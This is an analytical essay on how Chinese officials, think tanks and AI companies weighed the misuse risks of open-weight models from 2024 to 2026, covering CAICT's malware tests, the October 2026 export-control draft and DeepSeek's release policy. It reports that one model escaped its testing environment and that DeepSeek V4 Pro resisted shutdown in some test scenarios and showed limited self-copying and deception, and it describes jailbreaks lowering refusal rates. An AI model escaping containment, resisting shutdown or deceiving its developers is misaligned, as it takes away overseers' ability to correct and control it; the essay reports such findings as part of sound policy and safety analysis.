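On 24 November 2025 CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, published some figures on how much open models help criminals, in a 58-page report on AI safety, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025). Warnings about criminal misuse are easier to dismiss without such measurements. The report's preface describes its aim in the usual official terms, as setting a "safety core" (安全内核) inside the "flywheel of development" (发展飞轮).

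The researchers tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). According to AI Safety in China, the models had to write programs from descriptions (text-to-code), rewrite existing programs (code-to-code) and explain programs (code-to-text). The researchers looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse risks, such as producing malware when asked.

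The testers rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The worst results came from text-to-code tasks. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without modification. The models refused less than 40% of the time when the testers used more advanced tricks to get around the safeguards, and they resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes in 53.7% of cases.

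An attacker can try again after a failure, so the chance of eventually obtaining working attack code is higher than the success rate of about one in three. If the attempts were independent, three of them would give about a 70% chance. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse a similar one.

A government think tank ran these misuse tests on the models the country was proudest of, ten months after R1. The digest gives only the totals, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek's models were among the two with a high rating.

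The figures do not measure the marginal risk of open weights, because the published summary describes no comparison with closed models or a search engine. If a closed model also produced attack code a third of the time, that would suggest the problem is coding models in general rather than open weights. But the tests may understate the danger of openness, because the models still had their safeguards, which users of open models can remove.

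A model that can write working attack code may also still fail to carry out an attack. At about the same time, a team from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built PACEbench, a test in which models had to break into several connected machines without knowing which were vulnerable. The seven leading models tested managed some simple cases with a single flaw, but they did much worse against several machines, and none got past real defences such as a web application firewall. The team concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. A Chinese official in late 2025 could therefore be concerned by CAICT's results and still see no urgent reason to restrict open release.

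CAICT also ranked risks by how soon they need attention, based on their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Severe risks already present in AI systems come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but less severe. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broadly human abilities, gets "medium-low priority". CAICT thinks the harm would be very severe, but it considers the technology immature and the risk unlikely to materialize in the near term. It still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

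The reasons given for this ranking have nothing to do with openness or national pride, and many people outside China rank the risks in the same order, so the ranking is weak evidence of complacency after R1. But the method suits closed models better than open ones, because nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

The report also does not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, although CAICT's president had stressed those risks in public. Three days later the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". AI Safety in China believes this was the first central government policy document to highlight that combination, but the paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention AI. Official attention to misuse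 was uneven, and at this stage it had not led to any limit on publishing weights.

### The talks of summer 2026

That began to change in June 2026, when the commerce ministry led a series of closed-door talks about foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow. The state planning agency was also involved.

Three press reports in July described the measures under consideration, the first from Reuters on 7 July. RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises the Reuters report and lists possible export restrictions or licences for advanced models, potentially including open-weight ones. Officials were also considering whether to treat the theft or leak of Chinese model technology as an offence under the National Security Law, and whether to restrict funding for AI start-ups.

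Raffaele Huang and Tina Li of the Wall Street Journal then reported that officials might require laboratories to delay a public release or exclude certain users, such as foreign entities, if a review found sensitive technology in the product. Their sources stressed that the discussions were at an early stage.

The third report, from the Financial Times, appeared about a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to OODA Loop's summary, *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips*, the ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.AI) about limiting transfers of training data abroad and downloads of model weights by foreign users. Foreign customers could still use the models as a service.

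A limit on foreign downloads would in practice end ordinary open release. If the report is accurate, then in the same month that Xi told the Shanghai conference to encourage open source, officials were discussing with China's leading developers whether some weights should stay private.

Beijing's move toward restrictions came in 2026 rather than 2025 partly because the models had become more capable. RANE notes that Z.AI's GLM 5.2 was almost as good at finding software vulnerabilities as Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can detect security flaws on its own. The US government also set an example on 12 June, when it blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, this reinforced the view in Beijing that governments need tight control over powerful AI to prevent its misuse in cyberwarfare and the development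 of biological weapons. On a podcast by the consultancy Trivium China, one speaker said the space for Chinese models was shrinking from both sides, as American officials considered restrictions of their own.

Neither of these causes existed in early 2025, so the talks are not evidence that caution persisted throughout the celebration of R1. They do show that national pride in open models did not keep the government from considering limits once it saw a reason.

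### What the October draft would restrict

On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry published a draft revision of China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. They proposed 40 additions, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026).

Fourteen of the additions are bans and 26 are restrictions, which means that an exporter needs a licence. Xinhua published the ministry's explanation the same evening. The AI items treat open models in quite different ways:

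| Item | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Export ban |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Export licence |
| Core technology of the most advanced large models, including weights | Export licence, with automatic approval among the easier terms for open-source release |
| Technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers | No control (不纳入管理范围, "not brought within the scope of management") |

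A large model counts as advanced if it passes any one of three thresholds, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- Its capabilities are at a "global leading" level (能力达到全球领先水平), which a note defines as a place in the world's top ten on public evaluations.

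No Chinese model would currently meet the first threshold, because those trained with the most computation used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. Four Chinese models meet the second, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, but none of DeepSeek's do. The third is the vaguest, because a model could qualify by ranking in the top ten for overall performance, a specialised skill, usage or safety. The draft doesn't specify which organisation's rankings to use, and existing rankings often differ.

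Press accounts differ on whether the controls would cover only models that both meet these size or ranking thresholds and were trained on "important data". *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (Straits Times, 2026) describes controls on models that meet both conditions. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists models trained on important data as a separate category. The internet regulator defines such data broadly, as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. If both conditions must be met, a developer could avoid the controls by leaving such data out of training. If either is enough, large models would need a licence whatever their training data.

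### Misuse and the family assets

The draft reflects a worry that someone will use Chinese AI to do harm, and a different worry that foreigners will acquire technology China would rather keep for itself. Only the first counts as a warning about open models for the purposes of (Narrowing).

The ministry's spokesperson said that technology for generating malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, and could harm national security and "the common security of humanity" (人类共同安全) if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it. The spokesperson said controls were meant to "prevent misuse and malicious use" (防范滥用恶用) and keep AI under human control. Xinhua published these statements in Chinese for a general audience. Its long February 2025 article on the lessons of DeepSeek had mentioned only one public worry about AI, the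 loss of jobs.

The second worry is just as visible, because the same list covers solar panels and gene therapy, in which Chinese firms also lead. The spokesperson gave security reasons for those too, but polysilicon production technology is of little use to terrorists. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, endorses this motive. It describes a shift in China's thinking from "preventing outflow" (防流出) to "guarding the family assets" (護家底), and welcomes the idea that China now has leverage of its own after years of fearing that others would cut it off.

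By October 2026 a patriotic commentator could argue that China's achievement in AI was too valuable to give away. (Bundling) links national pride to openness, so it does not account for this argument. Pride in Chinese AI can support either openness or restriction, and which one it supports seems to depend on how far ahead China believes it is.

The form of the rule does not settle whether preventing misuse or protecting assets is the stronger motive. An export control does not stop a criminal inside China, which suggests that misuse is not the only concern. Foreigners may also still use restricted models through a website, an app or a programming interface, where they can ask for malware as easily as locals can. But the company can monitor requests and ban accounts there, so a regulator worried only about misuse might make the same exception. The registration rules look more like an attempt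 to protect assets. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before selling ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad or passing control of it to a foreign entity. ChinaTalk links the last requirement to the case of Manus, an agent start-up with Chinese roots. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but Chinese regulators had the deal reversed.

ChinaTalk attributes the controls on frontier models, chip designs and computing clusters mainly to protecting intellectual property, and those on cyber capabilities mainly to state security. The state security group also includes controls on technology for China's minority languages, which shows that anquan covers political control as well as protection from hackers. ChinaTalk adds that Xi does not separate the two motives. In a 2020 speech, he said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

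The ban on malicious-code technology, and probably the licence for vulnerability discovery, reflect official concern about misuse, but the licence for large models mostly does not. Counting all 23 AI items as warnings about harm would greatly exaggerate how worried the ministry is about open weights.

### Why open weights would survive the draft

The draft's text suggests that it would not shut down Chinese open models, although several observers initially thought it might. The ministry lists "encouraging open source and openness" (鼓励开源开放) as its second consideration, right after safety. Companies open-sourcing a restricted AI technology would get an automatic licence, which the spokesperson described as 即报即出, roughly "cleared as soon as you file". Models that are already public, such as R1 and Kimi K3, would stay outside the controls.

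Concordia AI described the controls as "not the end of open weight". Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, emphasised that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the flow of open models, though it is not doing so now. Both descriptions fit the draft. Even if licences were automatic, the government would learn about a release before it happened, and officials who later wanted to stop one could end automatic approval without creating a new system.

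The October draft also looks milder than what was discussed in July. The Financial Times had reported talks about limiting foreign downloads, and three months later the ministry proposed automatic approval for the releases that make such downloads possible. In its full answers, which the Chinese technology site IT Home reproduced, the ministry said it had listened to the major companies before drafting. The companies may have persuaded it not to propose stricter rules, or the press reports may have described one option among several, and not one that officials ever favoured.

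The ban is the part most likely to keep weights private. An automatic licence presumably helps only with restricted technology, since forbidden exports cannot be licensed. The ban's reach depends on what counts as technology for generating malicious code. If the ministry means specialised tools, the ban will hardly affect ordinary open models. If it means any model that can generate such code, CAICT's results are alarming for the industry, since people without expertise got working attack code from the open models CAICT tested in about a third of attempts. Bloomberg's Luz Ding and Mark Anderson describe the ban as covering AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, which fits either reading.

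The Straits Times expects the restrictions on very large models to hamper development. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters. ChinaTalk points out that companies could respond by building models just under two trillion parameters, or by rushing to release larger ones before the rules take effect, since the rules don't cover models that are already public.

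In the meantime, exporters have to judge whether their technology falls under the temporary registration rule. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source release. A developer who posts weights on a public website has no contract with the people who download them, but does give them a license to use the model abroad. It is therefore unclear whether that developer has to register first. Some companies acted before this was settled. Ding and Anderson reported in November, while the rules were still a draft, that Alibaba had launched its newest flagship model without publishing the weights.

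## What AI companies argued and which models they released

Two Chinese executives publicly disagreed about open models in spring 2024. Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, had said that open-sourcing large language models made no sense and that closed models would move further ahead as the technology advanced. In April, Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 told a Harvard forum that it was "nonsense" to claim open models were inferior. Caixin Global's *CX Daily* (2024) reported in June that many people took this as a reply to Li, and described the open-source question as one of the great debates in Chinese technology.

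In June 2025, five months after R1, Baidu published weights of its own. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had been a well-known critic of open release. His reversal is the kind of change (Narrowing) predicts, but his objection had been commercial, so dropping it did not remove any concern about harm from the debate.

### Quality and revenue

Li's claim seems to rest on business reasoning. If a company sells access to a closed model, it can use the revenue to train the next one, but if it gives the model away, it has to find that money elsewhere. On this reasoning, closed models should pull ahead over time. R1 cast doubt on that prediction, which did not address what criminals might do with a downloaded model.

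Li had a commercial reason to warn about misuse, since Baidu sold access to a closed model. But in Caixin Global's account he argued only about quality, which suggests that he didn't expect talk of danger to persuade a Chinese business audience. Zhou's position is more surprising, because he defended open models even though his company sells protection against hackers.

### Baidu and Zhipu change course

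Baidu announced in February 2025 that it would open the next generation of its Ernie models, and it released the weights of Ernie 4.5 on 30 June. Li had changed his mind about how to win customers. On a February earnings call, he said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that open-sourcing the best models greatly helps adoption.

Zhipu, now called Z.AI, changed its approach less. It had published the weights of smaller models since 2023 while selling access to its strongest. In July 2025 it released the weights of its flagship, GLM-4.5, under the MIT License, which DeepSeek had used for R1. The timing suggests that R1 helped persuade Zhipu's leaders to release their best model. Competition would also have pushed them to do so, though, because customers who can download R1 for free have little reason to pay for a closed model that is no better.

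Many other companies did the same. Chinese firms released dozens of open models in the months after R1, according to DT Next's *AI Hegemony*, and by the end of 2025 these made up a significant share of AI use worldwide. A company that only wanted to keep its users would have released open models too, though national pride may also have contributed.

Alibaba kept some of its models closed even when praise for openness was strongest. On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, it launched Qwen2.5-Max without publishing the weights. Three weeks later, Xinhua cited Alibaba's chairman in support of open models. Alibaba published the weights of its Qwen3 flagship in April but not those of the larger Qwen3-Max in September. These choices suggest that R1 had not made closed release shameful. But Alibaba could make them without saying anything about danger, so they show only that a firm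 could keep its own models closed, which is easier than arguing in public that others should.

The security industry had a commercial reason to warn about the dangers, but Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company QiAnXin, praised DeepSeek's thorough openness. He told China Securities Journal that it had created "technological equality" (技术平权) between large and small firms. The newspaper published his comments on 1 March 2025 in an article about AI risk, alongside the story of a sock seller in Yiwu who uses DeepSeek to write sales scripts for videos in several languages.

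Qi had also given an interview to the Chinese-language Global Times just after attending Xi's February meeting with entrepreneurs. The paper's website, Huanqiu, ran it under a headline about three ways to deal with AI security risks. Qi credited DeepSeek's open-source strategy with leading the industry into a more open and cooperative era. The editors introduced the security problem through cyberattacks on DeepSeek. Worry about these attacks is much easier to combine with pride in DeepSeek than worry about criminals using its model.

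### The Alibaba and Tencent essays

The companies' own researchers discussed misuse. Alibaba Research Institute published an essay on governing open-source AI on 10 March 2025, seven weeks after R1, and Tencent Research Institute followed on 26 March. According to Concordia AI's summaries, both institutes championed open-source development and warned that overregulation could stifle innovation. They also argued, much as Fu Ying had in Paris, that openness makes models more transparent and easier to audit.

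Both essays nevertheless acknowledged that publishing weights carries safety risks. The Tencent researchers emphasised misuse and loss of control once others deploy a model. The Alibaba researchers named a heightened risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, in the same month that Lou Qinjian told reporters DeepSeek had proved openness right.

The two teams then proposed different remedies. Alibaba's researchers wanted to judge an open release by its marginal risk over closed models. Under this standard, a company could in principle have to keep a model private, but how often depends on whether one compares what the models contain or what a malicious user can obtain from them. If an open model and a closed one contain the same knowledge about pathogens, openness seems to add no risk. But the closed model's owner can filter requests and ban accounts, so a malicious user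 may get much less out of it, and the second comparison therefore gives openness a higher marginal risk. Concordia AI's summary doesn't make clear which comparison the Alibaba researchers had in mind.

Tencent's researchers rejected a simple division between open and closed models because there are many degrees of access. They wanted the law to distinguish a model's developer from the businesses that deploy it, and criticised SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor had vetoed the previous September, for failing to do so. They also saw open-source licenses as a key means of assigning liability. A license can settle who is responsible when a hospital alters a model and the altered version gives bad advice, but someone using a model to build malware will ignore it.

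Alibaba's researchers also wanted to spread responsibility among cloud providers, hosting platforms, users, auditors and regulators. Concordia AI notes that both essays' emphasis on shared responsibility could be seen as a way for the companies to deflect their own responsibility and leave development less restrained. The suspicion is fair, because both companies develop models and would benefit from lighter duties on developers. Still, a company that only wanted to avoid regulation could have left biological weapons out of its essay.

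Under the categories used for scientists and lawyers, the essays call for safeguards, and Alibaba's marginal risk standard implies a case for withholding weights under some conditions. The essays discuss harm more explicitly than Li and Zhou did in their 2024 dispute. The comparison is rough because it sets executives speaking on a stage against researchers writing at length, but it does not support the idea that companies mentioned danger less after R1.

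### DeepSeek tests its own model

On 24 December 2024, less than four weeks before it released R1, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese firms endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments from the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body that works closely with CAICT. They agreed to fund safety teams, to test their models by attacking them as a hostile user would, and to allow outside oversight. CAICT asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledges. Concordia AI called the pledges the strongest collective position yet from Chinese industry, though nobody could enforce them. Its summary lists no pledge that restricts the publication of weights.

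DeepSeek's safety test results became widely known only in September 2025, when *Nature* published its article. The company ran R1 and V3 through six safety benchmarks and compared them with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both DeepSeek models scored slightly above average, according to tech360.tv. But DeepSeek rated R1 "relatively unsafe" without its external risk control system, which people don't get when they download the model.

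DeepSeek also tried to trick the models into dropping their safeguards. Every model tested, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5, then gave more unsafe answers, and the open models were the most vulnerable, according to the technology site Parameter.

The tests cover only part of what people fear from open models. Fang Liang, an expert member of the AI Industry Alliance, welcomed the article's greater detail, which included test attacks modelled on an Anthropic framework. In these attacks, testers try to make a model produce harmful speech. The case for withholding weights rests mainly on a more serious risk, that a model could help someone carry out an attack they could not manage otherwise.

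In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported, citing one unnamed person, that DeepSeek had also evaluated AI models internally for the most serious dangers. The newspaper added that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, do not announce such findings.

This secrecy is ambiguous evidence, because DeepSeek may have feared that bad results would embarrass a national champion, or it may have seen no advantage in publishing them when its Chinese competitors did not. The company was willing to publish some embarrassing results, since its *Nature* article reported that its most famous model was unsafe without outside protection. But *Nature* is a foreign journal whose referees can ask for such tests, so the company's frankness there tells us little about what it would say on Chinese television.

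### Holding back cyber abilities

By the summer of 2026, the strongest Chinese models were good enough at computer security that their developers treated some releases differently. These decisions are useful evidence because a company can praise openness and still withhold something. But the motives are hard to infer, because the same decision can improve safety, increase revenue and please a ministry.

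Z.AI has perhaps the best claim to a safety motive. Ding and Anderson report that before it made GLM-5.3 open-weight in August, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. Such warnings help only if they arrive before attackers have the same tool, and delaying a release costs a company money when rivals release new models every few weeks. Z.AI did this two months before the commerce ministry proposed its export ban. But the ministry had reportedly already talked to the company about limiting foreign downloads, so official pressure may have had some influence. Z.AI also took these steps before it announced a rule. The risk framework for open-weight models that it published with Concordia AI in September puts the most dangerous models in a red zone.

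Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested K3, the model broke out of its testing environment, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. Researchers said at the time that it lacked cybersecurity controls. By November, Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It may have been responding to the British finding or to the ban on exporting malicious-code technology that Beijing proposed in October. Both came before the change, so the timing does not show which one prompted it.

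Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. It also hired two outside firms to assess Hy4's risks before it published the weights, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report. The firms were Alice, a safety start-up with Israeli and American roots, and Fangcun AI of Beijing. Paying for tests before release is good evidence that Tencent was concerned about safety, because bad results could still have changed its decision.

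Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, gave a reason that month at an event in Hong Kong. He said that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". This was a plain warning, and Tencent itself publishes its models. But he spoke in Hong Kong, after the government had signalled similar concerns, so he took less of a risk than someone saying the same in February 2025 would have.

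Fangcun AI's founder, Xiaojian Li, told Ding and Anderson that stripping offensive material from training offers "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but cannot remove all risk. His firm had assessed Hy4 for Tencent, so he was not a neutral judge. But the method, like TC260's advice to exclude weapons data from training, can still work after users download the model.

Regulation may have shaped what the companies chose to cut. The reported reductions concern cyberattacks, which are also the subject of the ministry's proposed ban. A company worried about harm in general might have announced cuts to biological knowledge as well. But cyberattacks were also the more pressing problem, so a developer concerned only with preventing harm might have started with them too. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

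Alibaba scaled down offensive cyber abilities in its recent models, and in November it launched its newest flagship without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson connect the new caution among Chinese developers to the government's proposal. That may be right, but Alibaba had already kept flagships closed in January and September 2025, before the proposal existed, and it earns money by selling access to them. The company has not explained why it withheld the weights, and revenue accounts for the decision at least as well as fear of misuse does. Revenue is a weaker explanation for the reduced cyber abilities, because customers who test their own defences would pay for those abilities.

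### An outside test of V4 Pro

DeepSeek went further in public than it had a year earlier, commissioning and paying for an outside study of the risks of its flagship model, V4 Pro, in the version released in August 2026. Concordia AI published the study, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, on 26 November 2026. According to the study, DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome.

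The August version was considerably safer than the one DeepSeek had introduced in April. Báo Mới reports that V4 Pro showed only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its creators, but resisted attempts to shut it down in some test scenarios. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the safeguards can be bypassed. An attacker with enough technical skill could undo the improvements once the weights are available.

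Concordia AI is not fully independent, since it has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei and presumably hopes for more such work. But its report that the model resisted being switched off does not flatter DeepSeek. The study's timing is a greater weakness. Concordia AI published it three months after the model's release, so the published findings could influence only DeepSeek's later decisions, whereas Tencent had Hy4 assessed before release.

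### When DeepSeek may keep its weights private

A week later DeepSeek adopted a rule for such decisions. On 3 December 2026 it posted a summary of its policy on managing systemic risks from AI, *DeepSeek AI系统性风险管理政策摘要*, on its website. Liu (2026) gives the fullest account in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, written for the business news outlet Yicai.

The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour, and loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. DeepSeek says the danger depends on a model's tendencies, resources and setting as well as its abilities. A model that can deceive people but does not tend to poses a different problem from one that does.

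In each area DeepSeek compares a new model with those that already exist and assigns it one of three levels. IT Home's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* gives the release rules in similar terms to Liu:

| Level | How the new model compares in that risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety evaluations |
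| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, a test without guardrails, approval, and consideration of a staged release |
| L3 | At or beyond the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek shows and records an adequate safety margin between the remaining risk and its red lines |

At L2 and above, an ethics committee must approve any release of weights. It has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, law, policy and product, and can invite outside experts when necessary. Liu notes that a model that fails to meet the standard would stay unpublished while the company adjusts it.

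DeepSeek assesses the open release of a model separately from its website and API. Before releasing any model openly, it tests the model in all four areas without the safeguards that run on its own servers. This addresses the weakness it had found in R1, which was much safer inside DeepSeek's service than outside it. Neither Liu nor IT Home mentions testing a model after fine-tuning it to remove its refusals. Attackers can fine-tune any model they download in this way, so without such a test DeepSeek would probably underestimate what they could get from it.

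The levels apply the idea of marginal risk. An L1 model is weaker than one people can already download, so publishing it doesn't raise the highest capability available. It may still add danger if it is much smaller or cheaper to run, because more people could then use it. The harder cases are at L2, where each release raises the baseline for judging the next. Once DeepSeek publishes a stronger model, a rival's equally dangerous one no longer adds much risk, and a slightly weaker model from DeepSeek would fall to L1. The red lines should stop this escalation, and DeepSeek decides where they are and whether a model is too close to them.

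Similarly, the L3 rule applies when a model reaches the global frontier, which American companies have mostly set. If DeepSeek stays a few months behind them, its models can become far more capable each year without reaching L3. They would still need the red-line analysis at L2, but the presumption against publication might never take effect.

If these rules had been in force in January 2025, they would probably have affected R1, which was among the strongest open models of its day. If that strength carried over to any of the four risk areas, R1 would have been at L2 or above, and the committee would have had to approve the release that China celebrated. Nothing suggests that the committee would have refused.

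DeepSeek had mixed reasons for adopting the policy. The company says it remains committed to open weights, which it credits with helping research, innovation, transparency and society's defences. In a document on how its models work, it had long described itself as a team "adhering to an open-source approach". DeepSeek says the framework is meant to manage the risks while keeping the value of openness. CrowdStrike's report and Concordia AI's findings had just given it concrete reasons to worry, and the conditional rule against publishing L3 weights would not obviously help it market an open model.

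Regulatory pressure is just as visible. The public comment period on the export rules had ended on 15 November, and a company with its own review committee can more easily ask for automatic approval. DeepSeek may have been thinking of European regulators too, since the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also uses the term "systemic risk" and lists nearly the same four areas. American companies were also publicly slowing down. Liu mentions OpenAI's pause in training and Anthropic's decision to postpone work on its next model from November to January.

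Liu doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with profit, and a rival's new open model would tempt DeepSeek to rush a release. At the top level, however, safety and profit could both favor withholding the weights, because a developer that reaches the frontier earns more by selling access than by giving the weights away. Under this policy, it could keep them private and cite safety. Outsiders could tell which motive was behind the decision only if DeepSeek published the committee's reasons or also withheld the model from its paying customers.

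## Explanations for muted caution and how well they fit the record

Before 2026, hardly any Chinese experts publicly called for keeping a model's weights private. Most of those who worried about open models asked for tests, common standards or clearer liability. The celebration of R1 is one of at least six possible explanations, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Why people would hold back | What we should then see |
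|---|---|---|
| National pride | Criticism of open release sounds like criticism of a national triumph | Warnings become rare after January 2025 and stay rare while the pride lasts |
| Leaders' praise | Experts and editors learn the approved view from the top | People closest to the state go quiet first, and speak up when leaders do |
| Gains from openness | Companies and local governments benefit from free models | Companies that publish weights avoid the subject, and sellers of closed models raise it |
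| Foreign bans on DeepSeek | A warning sounds like support for Washington | Warnings fade as foreign pressure grows, especially about the risks foreigners mention |
| Trailing the American frontier | Chinese models seem too weak to be dangerous | Warnings grow as the models improve |
| Caution already scarce | Few people worried about open weights in the first place | R1's release makes no visible difference |

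These explanations can overlap. If caution was already scarce, we also need to know what made it scarce before R1 existed.

### Pride and praise from the top

Pride in openness predates R1. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, has described how thrilled Chinese engineers are when a Silicon Valley firm uses their free software. They want to prove that Chinese technology is good enough for foreigners. He calls this "some nationalism, some engineering pride", in a passage that ChinaTalk quoted in *DeepSeek: A Tragedy Foretold?* soon after R1's release. Engineers who feel this way are proud of publishing itself, so a proposal to stop publishing threatens a source of that pride.

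Pride in DeepSeek's success does not explain muted caution well, because warnings kept appearing while that pride lasted. Alibaba's researchers wrote about biological misuse of open models in March 2025, TC260 warned in September that criminals could exploit them, and CAICT published its malware tests in November. Pride had not faded by December, when DeepSeek became China's word of the year. Legal scholars published proposals for outright limits in 2026, when Chinese open models were still winning admirers abroad.

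Pride better explains muted caution among individual scientists than among institutions. Most of the warnings in 2025 came from institutions such as standards committees, which have no careers to protect. Andrew Yao kept warning about misuse after R1, but no reported remark of his mentions published weights. We would expect that from someone who found the topic awkward, although his July 2024 warning, made before R1, had not mentioned weights either.

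Official praise could discourage warnings more directly, since experts and editors watch what leaders endorse. Shortly after R1's release, ChinaTalk knew of only one government statement on DeepSeek, which called the open-source approach the company's "greatest strength". However, TC260 and CAICT, which both work under government bodies, were among the first to warn about misuse, although those who depend most on the state should have been the first to respond to such praise by staying quiet.

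This explanation fits 2026 much better, because companies grew more cautious after officials did. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in early November the state planning agency was speeding up safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. An official there described a broad consensus about AI's opportunities and risks. Tencent's chief AI scientist gave his warning about harmful models the same month.

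Chinese leaders had endorsed both openness and security all along, so any statement can be explained afterwards as obedience to one instruction or the other. Obedience would be a better explanation if we could use it to predict which instruction people would follow.

### Siding with Washington

Several foreign governments restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, mostly because they feared its app would send users' data to China. A Chinese expert who criticised DeepSeek at the time might have seemed to side with those governments.

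If foreign criticism of DeepSeek muted caution in China, it should have discouraged warnings about privacy, the concern foreigners raised most, more than warnings about pathogens or malware. There is little sign of that in the record. The Chinese article on open and closed models that praised DeepSeek raised privacy but omitted criminal misuse, which foreign governments had emphasized less.

American pressure in 2026 also had the opposite effect from what this explanation predicts. When Washington blocked foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models in June, officials in Beijing reportedly concluded that they needed tighter control too. But while officials can imitate an American policy without anyone doubting their loyalty, a young researcher may not be able to.

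By November 2026 a patriotic writer could defend restrictions. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) accused overseas media of sensationalising the export draft and blamed risk on the "uncontrolled and unregulated proliferation of cutting-edge technologies", giving the example of AI that generates malicious code. It also praised open source and was published in English for foreign readers, so it is weak evidence of what an expert could say at home. But because foreigners were now complaining about Chinese controls, a Chinese expert who wanted controls no longer sounded like them.

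### What research on self-censorship can tell us

Pride, official praise and foreign bans would all mute caution by making experts hold back what they think. Nobody seems to have measured this self-censorship among Chinese AI experts, but researchers have measured it among the wider public.

Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran a web survey in China with four list experiments, a method that estimates how many people hold a sensitive opinion without revealing who does. People in one group see a few harmless statements and report how many they agree with. People in a second group see the same statements plus a sensitive one, and also report only a number. Suppose the average is 1.6 in the first group and 2.3 in the second. Then about 70% of people agree with the sensitive statement. If 90% agree when asked directly, roughly 20 percentage points of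 the declared support are false.

Those numbers are invented, but the real gaps were similar. Depending on the question, support for the regime was 16 to 22 percentage points higher when people were asked directly than in the list experiments. The gap was largest among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents.

There are good reasons not to apply Robinson and Tannenberg's figures to AI researchers, although many of them are young and live in large cities and so might be expected to hide their opinions at least as much. The survey asked about support for the regime, a far more dangerous subject than software release policy. It also predates R1 by years, so it shows that people in China concealed opinions before 2025 but not whether they concealed more afterwards. And people usually falsify their answers toward the approved view, which was unclear for open weights because Xi wanted both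 openness and control.

Repeating the experiment on experts would be hard because there are few of them. With two groups of 100 experts and a typical spread in the answers, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, which is larger than the gaps Robinson and Tannenberg found among the public.

*Dilemma of Criticism* reports a survey experiment with about 60 Chinese media professionals who decide what to print. They were inclined to block challenges to the Party's leading role and to tolerate complaints about the government's performance. They were far more likely to censor a text that contained both.

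A warning that criminals could misuse an open model is, on its face, a technical complaint, which an editor should let through. It would be riskier to add that leaders had praised DeepSeek for political reasons. An expert could therefore probably have published a warning in 2025 if it stayed technical, and nearly all the surviving warnings are technical. However, the sample was only sixty people, and they were not judging articles about AI.

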